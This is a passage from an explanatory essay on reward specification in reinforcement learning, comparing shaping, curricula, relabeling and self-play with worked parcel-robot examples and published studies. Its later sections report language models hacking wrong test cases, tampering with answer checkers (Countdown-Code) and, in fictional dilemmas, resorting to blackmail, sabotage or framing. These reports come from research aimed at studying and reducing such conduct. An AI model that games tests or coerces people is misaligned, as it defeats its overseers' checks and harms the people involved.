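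The designer didn't have to know that the mouse would learn to go to the corner, but they did have to build a simulator in which the cheese could move. If the parcel robot's simulator always puts the lamp over the customer's door, the search can't produce a level with a misplaced lamp. The theorem covers every mix of levels in the simulator, but only those levels. A designer who leaves more details adjustable gets more protection, though some of the resulting levels may be impossible or irrelevant.

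The reward must also be correct on the rare levels that the search finds. Suppose that on 1 street in 10,000, a faulty sensor records a delivery each time the robot bumps the door, letting it collect 100 rewards in one trip. A robot that delivers its parcel normally earns 1 there and has a regret of 99. Under random sampling, exploiting the fault would add only about 0.01 to the average reward per trip, so training may never teach the robot to do it. A regret-based curriculum would return to that street until the robot had learned to bump the door. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases and suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain there.

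A reward can also omit something the designer wants from every training level. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on recorded traffic scenarios. They scored scenarios by regret, by learnability or by how far the car's behavior differed from that of the recorded drivers. With their curricula, the cars reached a 99 percent success rate a billion steps earlier than with random sampling. They also found that earning the most reward and driving realistically were separate qualities. If the reward doesn't include realistic driving, a car can have zero regret and still drive unrealistically.

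The reward is least reliable when the proxy goal is to please whoever assigns the reward. Friedl and colleagues' model, for example, may learn to predict an engineer's labels instead of judging whether code works. If a curriculum searched for code that the engineer misjudges, and the engineer labeled that code, the labels would reward the wrong goal and the extra practice would reinforce it.

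## Whether specification errors are removed or moved to the training distribution

A designer who does not change the reward still has to choose the levels, goals or opponents, and can get those wrong. Curricula, goal relabeling and self-play may therefore only move specification errors from the reward to the training distribution. The table lists the choices each method requires, with a typical mistake and a way to detect it.

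| Method | What the designer must choose | What a mistake looks like | Which check would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | The size of each bonus, when the robot earns it, and the score at the end of a trip | The robot moves back and forth to collect the bonus | Score the trained robot by the original reward alone |
| Curriculum | Which levels occur, how often, and what the last stage contains | The robot takes the courtyard route because the gate was usually unlocked in practice | Test on a sample of real streets, and on streets where lamps and other cues mislead |
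| Relabeling | Which goal each outcome counts as, and how much of the data to relabel | The robot jumps down the chute | Give the robot goals in advance and compare its success rate with its own estimates |
| Self-play in games | The opponents or partners, and the simulator's rules | The robot beats its copies but loses to a weak newcomer | Train a new opponent against the frozen robot, or pair the robot with people |
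| Self-play with generated tasks | The proposer's reward and the filter | The proposer writes contrived problems, or questions with several right answers | Inspect a sample of the problems, and test on problems from elsewhere |

Shaping is the easiest to check, because the designer already has the original reward. The other checks need something from outside the training setup, such as a sample of real streets for a curriculum or a new opponent for self-play. But a robot trained with shaping also practices on some set of streets, so its designer needs the curriculum check as well. Shaping therefore adds a possible source of error without removing any.

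### A written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward function with certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that an agent should therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of those situations. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behavior in those situations.

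Let $\tilde r$ be the written reward, $r^*$ a possible true reward and $\tilde M$ the environment that the designer had in mind. The probability that the designer writes $\tilde r$ is then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,V(\tilde r, r^*)\big).$$

$V(\tilde r, r^*)$ is the score under $r^*$ of the behavior that $\tilde r$ produces in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer picks good rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

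Suppose the parcel robot's written reward gives 10 for a delivery and subtracts 1 for each minute. On the actual estate, the robot comes to a flower bed. The delivery takes 4 minutes if the robot crosses the bed and 8 if it goes around. The designer may not care about the flowers, or may count the damage as a loss of 10.

| Route | Value if the designer doesn't mind | Value if the designer minds |
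|---|---|---|
| Across the flower bed | 6 | −4 |
| Around it | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50 percent chance to the designer minding if it crosses flower beds. If the designer was thinking of an estate without flower beds, a penalty for crossing them would have changed nothing there, so its absence is no evidence and the chance stays at 50 percent. Crossing is then worth 1 on average, so the robot should go around.

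If the designer was thinking of an estate with exactly this flower bed, the missing penalty is evidence that the designer doesn't mind the robot crossing it. With $\beta = 0.5$, a designer who doesn't mind would leave the penalty out 88 percent of the time, and one who minds would leave it out 5 percent of the time. The chance that the designer minds falls to about 5 percent, and crossing is worth 5.5 on average, so the robot should cross. The written reward is the same in both cases, so a robot that took it literally would always cross.

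Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated world, where a robot had to reach a target and keep off the grass. The training map had no lava, but lava covered 5 percent of the test map. Their robot sampled several possible true rewards and chose the path with the best worst-case result across them. It entered the lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally, even when it had only raw measurements and no lava detector. It had more trouble when the written reward relied on software that sorted terrain into known types, because the software could misclassify lava as the target.

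This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. The experiments used simulated designers, and the method assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes that assumption and requires only that Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards is feasible.

The argument also applies to curricula. If a level generator adds flower beds that the designer never thought about, training on the original reward will teach the robot to cross them. On those levels, the reward is no longer evidence of what the designer wants. The generator can also help if the designer sees the robot trample the flowers in simulation and adds a penalty before deployment.

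### How experts write rewards

In a survey of 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then studied the practice in a simple simulated grid world, where an agent should spend as many steps as possible without being hungry. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, it can drink only at the water, and on each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

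Booth and colleagues first tested 5,196 such reward functions with different settings of one learning algorithm. A reward function's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another, with rank correlations from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For example, one reward function led to a total score of roughly 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with a factor of 0.99. They also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions that people had written and found correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. A designer who adjusts the reward until training works may therefore be fitting it to the algorithm as much as to the task.

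They also watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design a reward for the same world. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain sparse reward, but 97 percent of participants added shaping. Of the final reward functions, 83 percent had the right optimal policy when the food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 47 percent did when the two were in opposite corners.

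One participant's reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy for this reward was the intended one when the food was near the water, but when the food was in the opposite corner, it was to stay at the water and remain hungry. On the smaller grid, the nearby food is 3 steps from the water, and the agent reaches it without becoming thirsty about 73 percent of the time. Food in the opposite corner is 9 steps away, which lowers that chance to about 39 percent and makes the steady 0.5 the better choice.

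In choosing reward values, 83 percent of participants ranked how good each condition was. Only about 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, though the algorithm optimizes that total. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 had rejected one that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm.

This is good evidence against improvised shaping. It is also more direct evidence for leaving the reward alone, since the plain sparse reward was the best of the 107 for two of the four algorithms. But the study covers only one small world, in which the sparse reward was learnable, and it doesn't show what the same people would have done if asked to design a curriculum. They might well have tested it on the easy layouts and missed the same problem.

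### What else designers shape

Designers seldom change only the reward or only the levels. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, argue that robotics researchers also routinely shape what the robot observes, what its actions control and when an attempt ends. They took standard simulated tasks, replaced one design choice at a time with a plain default, trained a policy and tested it in an environment with no shaping. The table gives the scores for a robot hand that manipulates an object and for a walking humanoid.

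| What they removed | Robot hand | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38,777 | 7,554 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 5,237 |
| Shaped actions | 21,530 | 67 |
| Shaped observations | 2,114 | 0 |
| Early end to failed attempts | 0 | 705 |
| Varied starting positions | 0 | 5,735 |

For the humanoid, using a sparse reward did less harm than leaving the actions or observations unshaped, or letting failed attempts continue. Choices about the reward, the actions, the observations and when an attempt ends can each introduce a specification error. For example, if an attempt ends when the robot falls, the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned, even though the reward function has no term for falls.

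When the hand practiced a single goal instead of many, its score rose to 141,155, probably because the unshaped test also had a single goal. For a designer who wants a hand that can reach many goals, this higher score is not an improvement.

The choices also depend on each other. Park and colleagues had a language model design parts of the setup for a four-legged robot. It did about as well as human experts when it designed only the reward (0.986 compared with 0.973) or only the observations (0.967), but the score fell to 0.196 when it designed both together. Booth and colleagues similarly found that a reward can work with one algorithm and fail with another. A designer therefore can't judge a reward as faithful by looking at it alone.

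### Self-play with a shaped reward

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, was trained through self-play but also had a shaped reward. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) write in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they aimed to maximize the chance of beating professionals, but in practice also rewarded things such as collecting resources. They considered these extra rewards important for successful training, chose them at the start based on their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later.

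OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and 20 percent against older ones. The designers subtracted the other team's reward from each team's own to keep the game zero-sum. The equilibrium guarantee for zero-sum games therefore applied to the shaped score, and a team that was unbeatable on that score might still lose at Dota 2.

Berner and colleagues also changed the situations the agents trained in. Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, was at first too strong for the agents, and they might have learned never to approach it. The designers therefore set its health at random, from almost nothing up to the normal value. The agents could see Roshan's health, so by the conditions for a safe curriculum, randomizing it need not have changed the best policy.

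Another change combined the two approaches. All five agents tended to stay together on one of the map's three main paths, which brought quick gains but gave up the resources on the others. The designers assigned each agent to certain paths at random and penalized it for leaving them. A later experiment suggested that this helped little.

The shaped reward did no obvious harm. OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of 7,257 public games over four days, although opponents abandoned many of them. Only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it. But we can't tell from this whether self-play or shaping kept the specification faithful, because the designers used both. The same is true of the wrestling agents trained by Bansal and colleagues and the cooking agents trained by Carroll and colleagues, whose training also started with shaping rewards.

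### When the labels are right and the data are not

Language models allow cleaner tests of the training distribution's effect, because researchers can judge each answer correctly and change only the data around it. The model that learned to choose option A is one case. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes another, in which the training and test problems even came from the same distribution.

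The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to write code that treated that case specially, which they counted as a hack. The experiment worked as follows:

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if that required a hack. It hacked 28 percent of the time.
2. They kept only honest solutions, using a language model as judge and then checking by hand.
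3. They removed the instruction to pass the tests, and trained the model to give these honest solutions to the plain problems.
4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model hacked more often than the original, though every solution in its training data was honest. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, hacking fell. They attribute the increase in hacking to the reasoning before the solutions, which still showed the effect of the instruction. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. When trained without the instruction, the model learned to reason this way unprompted.

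The same data also increased hacking in GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, it reduced hacking, but by less than training with the instruction left in did. The experiment used supervised training on a small dataset, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in reinforcement learning. The researchers also didn't train on the solutions without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation directly. They don't believe this mechanism explains why leading models hack today.

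The same technique can also improve behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's model Claude could pursue its assigned goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When they generated new responses with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and respect rules, and removed the instruction before training, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

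The assistant always did the right thing in both datasets, but the responses in the better one included more reasoning about ethics. A reward based only on the final action would have given both datasets the same score.

Training examples in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice looked less like the test but were even more effective for their size. Three million tokens (word pieces) of these examples produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

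Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem largely to a gap in training coverage. Almost all of Claude 4's training for harmless behavior consisted of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas involved using software tools. In a reinforcement learning experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the chats. The model improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful. They caution that better data can't replace correct rewards, and they don't expect these methods to prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

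Earlier training can also affect which values a model learns from fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different intended values, then fine-tuned both on the same examples of good behavior. The models could still adopt different values.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two roles. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical, and the model took each role about half the time.

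They then used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, with a reward for correct answers. Alice earns more reward on those questions, so the model learned to always answer as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labeled A and fell from 40 to 0 percent on the same questions labeled B. Training on B had the opposite effect. A policy that answered under both labels would have earned as much reward as Alice, but the model had never learned a role like that. The outcome of training therefore depended on the model's earlier habits as well as on the reward and the questions.

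In another version, the labels were years, and each role answered questions up to its own cutoff year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions made the model answer those, and further training on 2026 questions made it answer those too, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. If a developer kept updating such a model on recent tasks, it would always fail on the following year's tasks.

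Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is artificial. Their experiments show that this failure can occur even when the reward is correct, but not that ordinary models contain such roles.

### Which errors are easier to find and fix

A reward function often fits on a page, so a colleague can read every bonus in it. Few people will read ten thousand levels or training examples, and a small number of bad ones may be enough to do harm. In *Countdown-Code*, a test in which models can either solve a math problem or tamper with the program that checks the answer, fine-tuning could teach a model to cheat when as little as 1 percent of the training examples showed cheating.

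A short reward can still be hard to understand. About half of the participants in the study by Booth and colleagues got the task wrong, although they had to choose only four numbers. Mistakes in a training distribution also have an advantage, because many of them are factual. The designer can count how many gates are unlocked, but can't find out by observation how much a meter of progress should be worth.

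Leaving the reward unchanged gives designers a trustworthy way to score any policy on any new level, but designers who shape the reward can do the same by keeping the original for testing. Park and colleagues define the problem this way, letting designers shape the training environment however they like but always judging the result in the original one. Errors in the training distribution are harder to test for if the test levels come from the same generator, such as a simulator that never misplaces the lamp.

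Some errors in the reward or the training distribution are simple to fix. A designer can convert a bonus to the potential-based form or reduce it to zero before training ends. Adding the missing situations to the distribution can work just as well, as it did in CoinRun, but this may fix only the cases the designer added. The Go programs that trained against one attack lost to variations on it. After training on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those dilemmas.

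Stronger training can make both kinds of error worse, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and let $\delta$ be the share of training situations that one would have to replace to get the deployment distribution. No policy's average return can then differ by more than $\delta$ between training and deployment. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, the policy it produces satisfies

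$$J_Q(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} J_Q(\pi') - \varepsilon - 2\delta.$$

The factor of 2 appears because the chosen policy can score up to $\delta$ too high in training and the best policy up to $\delta$ too low. If the gate is unlocked on 90 percent of training trips and 50 percent of real ones, $\delta$ is 0.4. With perfect training, the robot can then lose at most 0.8, and in this case it loses 0.3.

For a shaped reward, let $B$ be the difference between the largest and smallest expected total bonus over all policies. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on the shaped reward is within $\varepsilon + B$ of optimal on the original reward. Better training reduces $\varepsilon$ but does not change $B$ or $\delta$. A strong learner will discover that it can collect a bonus by going back and forth, which a weak learner may never find.

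Shaping has a $B$ of 0 in its best case, when the bonus is potential-based and has a final score of zero. If the robot can collect a bonus repeatedly, $B$ may exceed 1, which would make the limit useless. A curriculum that only reweights levels changes the reward in a more restricted way and can't create such a loop, but if many deployment situations never occur in training, $\delta$ is close to 1 and its limit is useless too. The curriculum's limit also holds only if the reward is correct on every level, so a faulty door sensor would invalidate it.

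If a designer uses both methods, the possible losses add up to $\varepsilon + B + 2\delta$. A potential-based bonus and a final stage on the deployment distribution remove every term except $\varepsilon$, if the designer knows that distribution.
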